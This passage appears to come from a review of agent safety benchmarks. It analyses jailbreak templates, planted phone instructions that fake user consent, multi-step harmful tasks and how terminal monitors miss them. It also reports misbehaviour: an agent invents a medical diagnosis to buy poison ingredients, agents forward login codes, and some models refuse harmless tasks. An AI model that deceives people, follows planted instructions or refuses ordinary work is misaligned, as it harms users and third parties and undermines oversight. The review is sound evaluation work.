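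On other benchmarks, too, some agents look safe because they complete few tasks. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether desktop agents pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe or sensible. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B, completed 21.1% and 17.7% of the undesirable tasks, which the paper attributes to limited capability rather than alignment. Harmless twins of the tasks help expose such agents. *SEAM* (2026) tests whether agents notice everyday hazards, such as a drug interaction, that become apparent only when they combine two harmless facts. It reports both how often agents take the harmful action and how often they complete the harmless twins.

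### Whether newer models are riskier

Tian and colleagues also claim that newer models pose a higher risk of misuse as computer-use agents, even though they score better on earlier safety benchmarks. As evidence, they report that in the terminal Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 tasks to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 44, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.

The increases amount to three tasks out of 52 for Gemini and four for Claude. Treating the runs as independent samples gives 95% confidence intervals of −7 to +18 points for Gemini's 6-point increase and −11 to +27 for Claude's 8-point increase, and both include zero. The runs are not independent, because each pair of models attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis could be more sensitive. The most favourable case for the claim is that each newer model completed everything its predecessor did and a few tasks more. Even then,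 chance alone would produce a split as one-sided as Gemini's (3 to 0) one time in four, and one like Claude's (4 to 0) one time in eight.

In the same table, however, two newer models completed fewer tasks than their predecessors. GPT-5 completed eight fewer than GPT-4o, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed three fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 also refused 29 tasks, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. This increase of 27 percentage points has an interval of about 9 to 45, so it is better supported than either of the increases in success.

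The screen-control results are much stronger. Gemini's success rate rose 48 points, from 40.4% to 88.5% (interval 32 to 64), though the paper's text gives the difference as 44. Claude's rose 37 points, from 17.3% to 53.8% (interval 20 to 54).

Gemini's increase came entirely from greater skill, since the two Gemini models refused only one task between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also more skilful than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it refused far fewer tasks, 12 instead of 32. The results support the claim that a more capable model does more harm where refusals are rare, but they don't show that newer models are riskier in general.

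### The same prompts in chat and at a terminal

Across all nine models, successes on the 52 ordinary malicious prompts rose from 63 of 468 (13%) as chatbots to 131 (28%) as terminal agents. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 4% (2 prompts) to 21% (11 prompts), and Llama's rose from 10% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, falling from 15 prompts to 9.

This resembles the gap that Kumar and colleagues found between chatbots and browser agents, but the cause is harder to identify here. The harmful output is much the same in both conditions, because an agent that complies writes its answer into a text file. The conditions differ mainly in the context surrounding the request.

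The agent's system prompt tells the model to try its best and not to declare a task impossible lightly. It allows only a short reflection followed by a command or code, and none of the permitted codes means "I refuse". The prompt also tells the model to save a comprehensive answer when the user asks for knowledge or "unrestricted information", which could itself encourage compliance. Many models still refused, but a chatbot given similar instructions might also have refused less often.

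The chatbots may also differ from the agents' backbone models. Tian and colleagues describe the two conditions as differing only in the system prompt, but their appendix lists the chatbots as consumer websites, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai. These sites may have their own system prompts, extra classifiers or different versions of the models, which could explain part of the gap.

Another comparison in the same data avoids both confounds. At the terminal, the nine models refused 72% of the ordinary malicious prompts but only 23% of the computer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 43 of the 52 prompts and just one of the computer tasks. The system prompt was the same in both cases, so its wording can't explain the difference. Refusal training may cover harmful text better than harmful actions, as the BrowserART results also suggested. Many of the computer tasks are also ambiguous, because administrators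 and security testers do similar things on their own machines.

### Monitors that watch the terminal

Tian and colleagues then tried four models as monitors: GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet. The monitor inspected each action as the agent worked, and a task counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any point. In the main condition, the monitor also saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning.

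On average, the monitors detected 77% of the computer tasks and 94% of the ordinary malicious prompts. The 77% is a detection rate, although the researchers call it "accuracy". All the tasks were malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment can't show how often these monitors would interrupt harmless work.

The 77% also includes tasks that the agent refused, where the monitors had nothing left to stop. GPT-5 refused more than half of its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing, so their results better show how often the monitors would stop a harmful task. The monitors detected 74% of these three agents' tasks on average, so they would have let the agent continue in roughly a quarter of cases.

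When monitors saw neither the instruction nor the agent's reasoning, their average detection rate fell from 77% to 65%. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context, since copying pictures to another folder, for instance, could be a backup or preparation for theft. But this condition excluded the tasks that the agent refused at once, so the two averages cover different tasks. For the three agents that rarely refused, the tasks were nearly identical in both conditions, and the rate fell only from 74% to 72%. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one run, the agent's account of its work made a deliberate overload look like a legitimate stress test, and only the monitor without that account flagged it.

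Newer models were not consistently better monitors. Claude 4 Sonnet detected 76% of the computer tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72%, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 78% and GPT-4o 81%. Changing the monitoring procedure helped more, at least when Claude 4 Sonnet was the agent. Detection of its harmful tasks improved by up to 13% when the monitor first summarised each interaction and then judged the summaries together.

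### OS-Harm and harm the user did not ask for

CUAHarm covers only malicious users. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberate misuse, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model itself. Its 150 tasks run in OSWorld, an existing environment for testing agents on a real desktop, and use applications such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The harms include harassment, copyright infringement, disinformation and data theft.

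A script that checks files would miss many of these harms because they depend on what a text means. Kuntz and colleagues instead use a language model to judge whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. They compared its verdicts with human annotators' using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, at most 1. The judge scored 0.76 on completion and 0.79 on safety. This is good agreement, but the judge still makes enough errors that small differences between models are unreliable.

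The agents ran on models including o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models complied directly with many of the misuse requests. They were also relatively vulnerable to fixed injections, which the attacker doesn't adapt to the agent, and occasionally took unsafe actions when there was no attacker.

Here too, an agent can appear safe because it is unable to complete the task. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-4o agent without added safeguards on the injection and misbehaviour tasks. It complied with the safety policy in 87% of tasks but completed only 22%. Every completed task was compliant, so in 65% of tasks the agent complied without finishing. It may have sensibly stopped in some of those runs. Others may have ended before it encountered anything dangerous, as happened when Liao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with planted instructions.

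*OSGuard* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this type because many of their tasks make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. It instead uses ordinary desktop tasks with harmless instructions and no overt attack, so the danger lies in how the agent carries them out. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) combines harmless instructions with harmful surroundings.

### AgentHazard and harm spread over several steps

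In CUAHarm, the model can usually read the harmful aim in the instruction. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested what happens when the aim is spread over several requests that each look like normal work. (*AgentHazard* is unrelated to an earlier benchmark of the same name from *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), which tests phone agents against misleading content from third parties.)

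*AgentHazard* has 2,653 instances covering ten attack strategies and ten kinds of harm, including data theft and resource exhaustion. A typical instance gives the agent an incomplete file and a debugging or maintenance job that it can finish only by producing something harmful. The strategies include splitting a goal into routine subtasks, presenting dangerous actions as a security audit, and hiding instructions in documents. In this report's terms, most of the instances are jailbreaks, but a few are direct requests and some resemble injections. The benchmark doesn't include a plainly worded version of each instance, so its results can't show how much the disguise increases compliance.

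Feng and colleagues generated more than 8,000 candidate tasks and ran them in sandboxes with one open model, Qwen3-Coder. They discarded those that did not run or did not serve the intended harm, and people reviewed the rest. This filtering may have favoured tasks on which Qwen3-Coder did harm, which would inflate that model's attack success rate of 73.6%.

For the main results, a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each full trajectory by whether the agent had carried out harmful behaviour. Each agent combined an openly available model with one of three scaffolds: Claude Code (Anthropic's command-line agent), OpenClaw or IFlow. No agent in the published results ran on a closed model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the Claude Code results don't describe Anthropic's models. The table shows the ASR of the six models that ran on all three scaffolds.

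| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

The scaffold can affect ASR more than the model does. Kimi-K2's ASR was 24.6% with Claude Code and 90.0% with IFlow. The 90.0% figure is from the paper's appendix, although its main text gives 82.9% as the highest rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that system prompts, tool routing and permission limits may explain the differences between scaffolds, but they did not test these separately. They also write that OpenClaw consistently gave higher rates than Claude Code, but three of the six models had lower rates with OpenClaw. Only IFlow raised the ASR of every model.

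*AgentHazard* describes Qwen2.5-72B as relatively conservative because of its low ASR on the first two scaffolds, but its 80.5% ASR on IFlow makes that doubtful. The model may refuse more often on Claude Code, or it may fail to operate that scaffold's tools. It is impossible to tell which from the ASR because *AgentHazard* doesn't report refusals separately.

To see when harm appears, Feng and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's trajectories up to each successive step. On IFlow, the judge found harm in 23% of the runs after the first step and 68% after the third. The rate rose from 30% to 68% on OpenClaw, but only from 34% to 45% on Claude Code. A test that stopped after one step would have missed much of the harm on IFlow and OpenClaw, and less on Claude Code. The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because the final rates in this analysis don't all match the main results. For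 Claude Code, the final rate is 43% in this analysis and 58% in the main results.

Harm spread over several steps is also hard for separate input classifiers to detect. Feng and colleagues gave four of them the task descriptions, without the agent's actions. After the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the instances. After all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15% and 17%. Because the rates were similar across sizes, Feng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from the training data rather than model size.

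## Harmful and risky tasks on phones

BrowserART and CUAHarm test agents mostly on requests that are harmful in themselves. Phone agents often have to handle tasks where the harm may instead lie in a photo, note or message that they open only after starting work. MobileSafetyBench, a set of tasks on emulated phones, covers both situations. Lee and colleagues released it in 2024, then enlarged it to 250 tasks and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

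### How MobileSafetyBench defines and scores risk

The emulated phone has 13 applications, including ones for messages, photos, notes, maps and banking. Lee and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios and used each one twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a hint listing the actions needed. This produced 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk tasks. The other 50 tasks test indirect prompt injection.

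Ten people from outside the research team read each instruction with a description of what was on the phone, then rated the harm that would follow from obeying it, from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe). Scenarios with an average above 2 were classed as high-risk. Lee and colleagues removed some scenarios to separate the groups, so low-risk scenarios average at most 1.5 and high-risk ones at least 2.2. A rating of 2.2 is still only slightly worse than "minor harm". An agent arguably shouldn't refuse such a task, though asking the user first would rarely be a mistake.

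The raters needed to know what was on the phone because a risky task can have the same instruction as a harmless one, as in the photo-sharing pair described earlier. A filter that checks only the instruction will classify both tasks the same way, so it will misclassify one of them. More training on harmful instructions can't fix this, because the risk doesn't appear in the instruction.

A script scores each run separately on whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it refused. To check the goal, the script might look for the image file in the receiving device's download folder. Asking for consent also counts as a refusal, and either response ends the run. No other careful behaviour counts as preventing harm. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes tried to delete sensitive details from a text before sharing it, usually without success, but even a successful attempt would not have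 counted.

### Refusing risky tasks but not harmless ones

GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks and 60% of the high-risk ones. It refused 31% of the high-risk tasks and neither refused nor finished about 9%. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, refused 67% of the high-risk tasks, but it also refused 73% of the low-risk ones, so its refusals had little to do with risk.

No agent, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. The exact rates for these two models appear only in a chart.

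An earlier version of the paper, with 35 low-risk and 35 high-risk tasks, shows how three models from 2024 stopped. All three agents were prompted to list safety considerations before acting. The counts below are calculated from that version's percentages.

| Agent | High-risk tasks stopped | Low-risk tasks stopped | Stopped by asking for consent | Stopped by refusing outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
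| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 15 | 34 | 8 |

Gemini stopped more high-risk tasks than any other model, but in 34 of its 42 stops it only asked the user for permission. Even if all eight of its refusals were on high-risk tasks, it refused fewer than a quarter of those tasks. Claude stopped fewer high-risk tasks than Gemini but refused more often, and it rarely interrupted a low-risk task.

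Asking for confirmation can protect a well-meaning user but doesn't stop a malicious one. MobileSafetyBench combines tasks from both kinds of user in one rate, so the rate is better evidence of protection from accidents than of resistance to misuse.

The agents did best when the harm was in the instruction itself. All three refused to send an offensive message that the user had dictated. They did worse on tasks involving private information, where GPT-4o stopped 15% of the high-risk tasks and Claude stopped 46%. In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to forward the latest message, which contains a login code and a warning not to share it. Without the safety prompt, Claude forwarded both the code and the warning.

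*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines what a phone agent does next at a risky moment and classifies it as a safe action, an unsafe action, or a failure to do anything useful. This distinguishes cautious agents from incapable ones.

### Recognising a risk when asked and when acting

To find out whether the agents missed the risks or ignored them, Lee and colleagues extracted the risky content from the phone tasks and asked the same models to classify it. GPT-4o recognised the risk in 92% of cases but handled only 36% safely as an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recognised 92% and handled 66% safely. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no such gap, recognising 80% and handling 82% safely.

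(GPT-4o's 36% is higher than the 31% reported above, and Gemini's 82% is above the 70% maximum. The likely reason is that this comparison leaves out the tasks with hints. If so, GPT-4o refused 18 of the 50 tasks without a hint and 13 of the 50 with one, so being told how to do a task may have made it slightly less likely to refuse.)

One objection is that the question gives away much of the answer. It includes an instruction to act as a risk classifier and definitions of four types of risk, and the model can name up to two. An agent in the middle of a task gets no such help. The scoring is also generous, because an answer counts as correct if either named type matches a label chosen by the human raters. Most of the high-risk scenarios are labeled "ethical compliance" or "private information", so a model that always gave those two answers would score between 66% and 72%, not far below Gemini's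 80%. The comparison covers only high-risk tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

The agent also has to find the risky content before it can react. In one task, the user asks for directions to a place that a contact mentioned in a text message. Claude read the latest message in the list, found the place and opened the map, but never opened the full conversation, which was about a drug deal. In the question-and-answer test, the model received the whole conversation.

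A newer study, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of these problems. It gave models 144 harmful phone tasks and asked whether each was harmful and why, without supplying a list of risk types. It kept the agent's system prompt and the screenshot, and added 144 harmless tasks as a control. The last column below shows how often the same models refused the same harmful tasks when acting as agents on recorded screenshots.

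| Model | Harmful tasks recognised when asked | Harmless tasks judged harmless | Harmful tasks refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 91.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 84.7% | 8.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 100% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 100% | 0% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 100% | 0% |

All six models recognised far more harmful tasks than they refused. Qwen3.5-Plus recognised 93% of the harmful tasks and almost never misjudged a harmless one, but it refused only 3%. The list of risk types in MobileSafetyBench therefore can't be the main reason for gaps like this.

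The harmless tasks came from another benchmark and did not closely match the harmful ones, which probably made the two easier to tell apart. Asking a model "is this harmful?" also prompts it to look for harm. The results therefore show that the models can recognise most of these tasks as harmful when asked, but not that they notice the harm while acting and go ahead anyway.

### Making the agent write down the risks

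If a model detects risks mainly when it is made to check for them, the scaffold could require a check at every step. Lee and colleagues' safety prompt does this by giving the model safety guidelines and requiring it to write down the risks before each action. With GPT-4o, the prompt raised refusals of high-risk tasks from 6% to 36%. The guidelines alone raised them only to 10%, a difference of two tasks out of 50 that could easily be chance.

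The prompt's effect on low-risk tasks depends on the model. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the prompt raised the share of high-risk tasks that Claude stopped from 37% to 54%, while its results on low-risk tasks stayed the same. Gemini's share rose from 43% to 77%, but it also stopped 43% of the low-risk tasks, up from 14%. Much of the change in Gemini was therefore general caution, while Claude got better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

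Lee and colleagues found that agents often ignored risks they had written down themselves. An agent can also warn about the wrong risk. In the drug deal task, Claude noted that it should be careful not to share the private messages on the screen, then opened the map.

Lee and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. It couldn't read images, so they compared it with GPT-4o on tasks whose risks appear in text.

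| Model and prompt | High-risk tasks stopped | Low-risk tasks stopped | Low-risk tasks completed | Seconds per step, high-risk tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 10% | 0% | 83% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, safety prompt | 33% | 10% | 79% | 4.5 |
| o1-preview, basic | 60% | 0% | 93% | 17.6 |
| o1-preview, safety prompt | 83% | 21% | 76% | 29.1 |

With the basic prompt, o1-preview stopped six times as many high-risk tasks as GPT-4o and completed more of the low-risk ones. The safety prompt raised the share of high-risk tasks that o1-preview stopped by another 23 percentage points, but the agent then also stopped a fifth of the low-risk tasks.

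It was also slow. Most tasks allow 15 steps, which would take more than seven minutes at 29 seconds each, compared with about one minute for GPT-4o. These delays were measured on a preview model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current products. The safety problem remains, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they answer, but neither refused more than 70% of the high-risk tasks in the enlarged benchmark.

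### Filter messages treated as formatting errors

Some providers run a separate filter that can replace a model's reply with its own message. In chat, the user sees that message and the exchange stops. In MobileSafetyBench, the reply goes to the scaffold, which requires a fixed format with four or five labelled fields, including the next action. Because the filter's message doesn't fit this format, the scaffold treats it as a formatting error, adds a warning to follow the required format, and queries the model again.

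The run ends only if the filter blocks three replies in a row at the same step, and Lee and colleagues then count the harm as prevented. This rule weakens any filter that might let a reply through. If a filter blocked 80% of replies to a request and the three attempts were independent, it would end the run at that step only 51% of the time (0.8³). Real attempts resemble one another, so the drop is probably smaller, but retries can never make the filter stricter.

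Some filters held through three attempts. In the earlier version, filters accounted for 44% of the stops (about 7 of 16) by the Claude agent with the basic prompt. Without those stops, this agent would have looked much less safe. Filters accounted for none of the stops by the other two agents or by Claude with the safety prompt.

In the earlier version, Lee and colleagues also tested a provider's filter directly by running the Gemini 1.5 agent with Google's adjustable safety settings turned off and then at their strictest. The agent stopped 77% of the high-risk tasks without the filter and 74% with it, a difference of one task out of 35. They explain that the filter worked mostly on tasks the model already refused.

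The filter could not help much in this test because the agent was using the safety prompt, which left only eight high-risk tasks to stop. The basic prompt, with which Gemini stopped 43%, would have been a harder test.

The paper's examples give a better reason to doubt the filter. It can detect an offensive text message sent through a dedicated command, because the command includes the offensive words. But when an agent forwards private information, its final action may be only a tap on a numbered button, which contains no harmful text to block.

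### Planted instructions on phones

The injection tasks began as ten scenarios in which a stranger's message or a social media post contains instructions for the agent. The planted text imitates the format of the agent's own prompt and claims that the user has already consented. Lee and colleagues then made four more versions of each scenario by translating the text or using known jailbreak methods such as role-play. Three agents resisted 3, 8 and 15 of the resulting 50 attacks.

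Even the best of them therefore failed 70% of the time. In the earlier version, which had only the ten original scenarios, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks in none of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro in one and o1-preview in two. All of these attacks assume the attacker knows the format of the agent's prompt, which is realistic for an open-source scaffold but less so for a commercial product.

The safety prompt did not help much here, and one of Claude's runs suggests why. The agent wrote that a financial transaction needed care, but then reasoned that the user's explicit consent, which was part of the planted text, reduced the risk. When the researchers replaced that text with an ordinary bank reminder, the agent read it and finished the task normally.

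Later work suggests that phone agents are still vulnerable. *MobileProbe* (2026), which generates injections automatically and improves them using feedback from the agent's runs, reports attack success rates above 85% on all three agents it tested. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) makes such rates easier to interpret by leaving out runs in which the agent was not capable enough to reach the planted text, so that these failures don't count as resistance to the attack.

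### Misuse on real phones

Sun and colleagues also tested how agents respond to users who intend harm. They wrote 144 tasks based on real violations of six laws and regulations, then expanded these into 1,381 variants for 27 commercial apps. The tasks include harassment, fraud, fake reviews and the purchase of restricted goods, and all are direct requests without a jailbreak.

They gave each model the 1,381 instructions with a picture of the phone's home screen and recorded whether it refused at the first step. They then ran five agents on a physical phone for 50 of the tasks. A person had to approve each action and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have published an abusive comment. "Completed" below means the agent did everything needed for the task, although in most cases nobody outside the laboratory received the result.

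| Agent | Refused at first step (1,381 tasks) | Refused on the phone (of 50) | Completed on the phone (of 50) | Completion when not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 38 | 3 | 25% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 10 | 39 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 7 | 43 | 100% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0 | 39 | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0 | 48 | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task that it didn't refuse. Many of the desktop agents in CUAHarm failed at harmful tasks because they couldn't operate the screen, but such failures were rare here. Only GPT-5.4 resisted most of the tasks, mainly by refusing them.

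GPT-5.4 refused 76% of the tasks on the phone, twice its rate at the first step. Sun and colleagues conclude that agents often begin a harmful task and refuse partway through, so a test of the first step alone underestimates refusals. The test on recorded screenshots may have the same weakness, because it ends as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one and so can miss later refusals. For GPT-5.4, the gap between recognising harm and refusing it may therefore be closer to 20 points than to the 58 in the earlier table. The gap doesn't shrink for GUI-Owl and AutoGLM-Phone, which refused no tasks in any of the three tests.

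Sun and colleagues report that their recorded and live tests agree on whether the agent refused in 89.6% of 250 cases. But 100 of those cases come from two agents that never refuse, so the tests agree on them automatically. In the other 150, they agree 83% of the time.

GUI-Owl took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. It also runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a malicious user can run it without any provider's filter.

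Most of the commercial models refused harassment more often than harm that looks like ordinary app use. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks and 1.4% of the fraud tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of the harassment tasks but only 5.9% of the tasks that spread false information. A fraud task may consist of posting a contact detail or sending a friendly message. In the test on recorded screenshots, almost every agent completed fraud tasks at a higher rate than any other type of task.

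The legal definition of misuse makes the labels traceable, but it also lowers the refusal rates of models trained to other standards. About 12% of the original tasks concern "social polarization", which includes showing off wealth and arguing against marriage. Many developers would not want a model to refuse such tasks. This objection applies much less to fraud and harassment.

In separate case studies, Sun and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to buy combinations of products that could produce toxic substances or explosions. None refused at any step, and all three paid. When one product required a prescription, Claude invented a diagnosis, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and completed the order, although the user had not told it to deceive anyone. These few selected cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that GPT-5.4's 76% refusal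 rate did not extend to some of the most dangerous requests in the study.

Other designs have produced higher refusal rates. *PhoneHarness* (2026) pairs a model that plans with another that operates the screen. Four such pairs refused between 80.0% and 90.0% of dangerous actions. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 tasks, in which case the best and worst pairs would differ by three tasks.

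Two of these pairs used AutoGLM-Phone as the screen operator and refused 80.0% and 90.0% of tasks, although AutoGLM-Phone refused nothing in Sun and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ, so the rates are not directly comparable, but most of the refusals presumably came from the planning model. Two further benchmarks, in *CORA* (2026) with 300 tasks and *OS-Sentinel* (2025) with 204, are used mainly to test safeguards added to phone agents.

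## Success rates under deliberate attack

A filter that blocks direct harmful requests may still fail when a user or third party deliberately tries to get past it.

### One fixed template on many models

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks, expanded to 440 with variations, in 11 categories including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a seller of forged passports and order one by email. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a set order because one call supplies the information for the next.

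A script gives partial credit for each correct step, such as emailing the right address, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. The harm score is the average across tasks. A second set of tasks covers the same topics with harmless aims.

The main attack was a template, a fixed block of text that goes in front of the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues took it from earlier work on chatbots, adapted it to mention tool calls, and tuned it mainly on one held-out task. They then used the same text on every model, with one try per task. The table shows seven of their 15 models, all from 2024.

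| Model | Refused, plain | Refused, template | Harm score, plain | Harm score, template | Score when not refused, template | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 41.7% | 14.4% | 45.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% |
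| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0% | 82.2% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 90.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 41.5% | 38.6% |

With the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from refusing most tasks to carrying out most of them. The template had no effect on Llama 3.1 405B, and Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with it. Resisting one template is weak evidence of robustness, because the human rewrites in BrowserART worked well on Llama 3.1 405B.

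### Why competence after a jailbreak matters

Some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as less cautious. In chat, the user can often tolerate this. A flawed answer may still contain the useful part, the user can ask again, and if the model starts to answer and then refuses to continue, the harmful text is already on the screen.

An attack could defeat the filter completely and still cause little harm, because the agent must then get a whole chain of actions right. If a task takes eight steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish about 66% of such tasks (0.95⁸). If a jailbreak lowered its reliability to 85% per step, the agent would finish only 27%.

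Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained about as capable under the template, scoring 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82.0% on the harmless ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that jailbroken agents generally keep their basic competence. This slightly overstates the result, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored about six points lower on the harmful tasks they didn't refuse than on harmless ones, and GPT-4o mini scored ten points lower, though these losses are too small to protect anyone.

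AgentHarm's tools are simulated. When an agent "sends" an email, it calls a small function that reports success, and a web search returns a prepared list. The agent never has to find a button or read a screen, so its success is weak evidence that it could do the same harm on a real device. GPT-4o, for instance, completed none of CUAHarm's computer tasks by mouse and keyboard.

AgentHarm does include a comparison that BrowserART lacks, with the same jailbreak on agents and chatbots. The researchers rewrote some tasks so that a model could answer them without tools. With the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 29.5% of the tasks as an agent and 72.7% as a chatbot, and GPT-4o refused 9.1% and 31.8%. Claude 3 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with 90.9% and 72.7%. So jailbreaks may sometimes work better on agents, but the researchers had adapted this template for agents, which could explain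 part of its weaker effect in chat. The sample was also small. (The percentages fit 44 tasks, although the paper mentions 76.)

### Jailbreaks on models from 2025 and 2026

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on newer models, using a jailbreak adapted from the same source as the 2024 template.

| Model | Harm score, plain | Harm score, jailbreak |
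|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% |

The attack still cut DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate from 47.7% to zero. It more than doubled GPT-5.2's score, but from a low starting point. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more often with the jailbreak than without it, possibly because the template itself triggered refusals. Templates of this kind have been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to resist them. The smaller effects therefore show progress against one known attack, and a newly written one might still succeed.

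Refusal rates alone can be misleading. The jailbreak cut Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate from 61.9% to 44.9%, but the model's harm score did not rise. Yildirim suggests that a jailbreak can disrupt a model's work as well as fail to persuade it. Small differences between scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because a short, ordinary description of the user's job and hobbies lowered GPT-5.2's score on *harmless* tasks from 62.3% to 55.7%.

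xAI also publishes AgentHarm results. Its *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports answer rates of at most 14%, and its *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30%. Both figures probably come from tests without an attack, since the *Grok 4 model card* (2025) specifies that its AgentHarm test did not involve one.

*LITMUS* (2026) tests jailbreaks in real operating systems, which removes the main limitation of AgentHarm. Attacks on DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 71.5% of the time overall. In one category of tasks, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and 46.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another category, attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 96.7% of the time, but the spread between runs suggests that this category has only about ten tasks.

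Disguising a harmful request does not always make an agent more likely to carry it out. In Feng and colleagues' AgentHazard tests, with Claude Code as the scaffold, Kimi-K2 and Qwen2.5-72B each carried out 21.6% of direct requests. The most effective of the nine other attack strategies raised the rate to 37% for Kimi-K2 and 34% for Qwen2.5-72B. But three of the nine had lower success rates than direct requests against Kimi-K2, and six did against Qwen2.5-72B. Some of this variation may come from the tasks, which differ between strategies.

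### Why a request filter cannot see planted instructions

A jailbreak request contains the user's harmful aim, even if disguised, but in an indirect prompt injection the harmful instruction comes from content the agent reads during the task. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a program by following the advice in a forum thread, where someone has added a comment telling agents to delete a security folder first. The user's request is the same with or without the comment. As with the photo-sharing tasks on phones, a filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two cases, so it could stop the attack only by blocking everyone who asks for help installing the program.

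The planted text reaches the model in an observation, after the user's request has passed the filter. A classifier that reads observations receives this text but must make a harder judgement, because installation guides are full of commands, many of which change system settings for good reasons. Whether a command is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether it serves the user's request.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested agents on tasks that combine harmless instructions with harmful surroundings. Every end-to-end model except the Claude models proceeded in 100% of the tasks, and most agent frameworks did so in about 95% or more, whichever backbone model they used. These rates are high partly because an agent counts as proceeding if it fails to refuse explicitly in at least one of three runs, which includes agents that never noticed the harmful content.

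### Planted text in forums, chats and files

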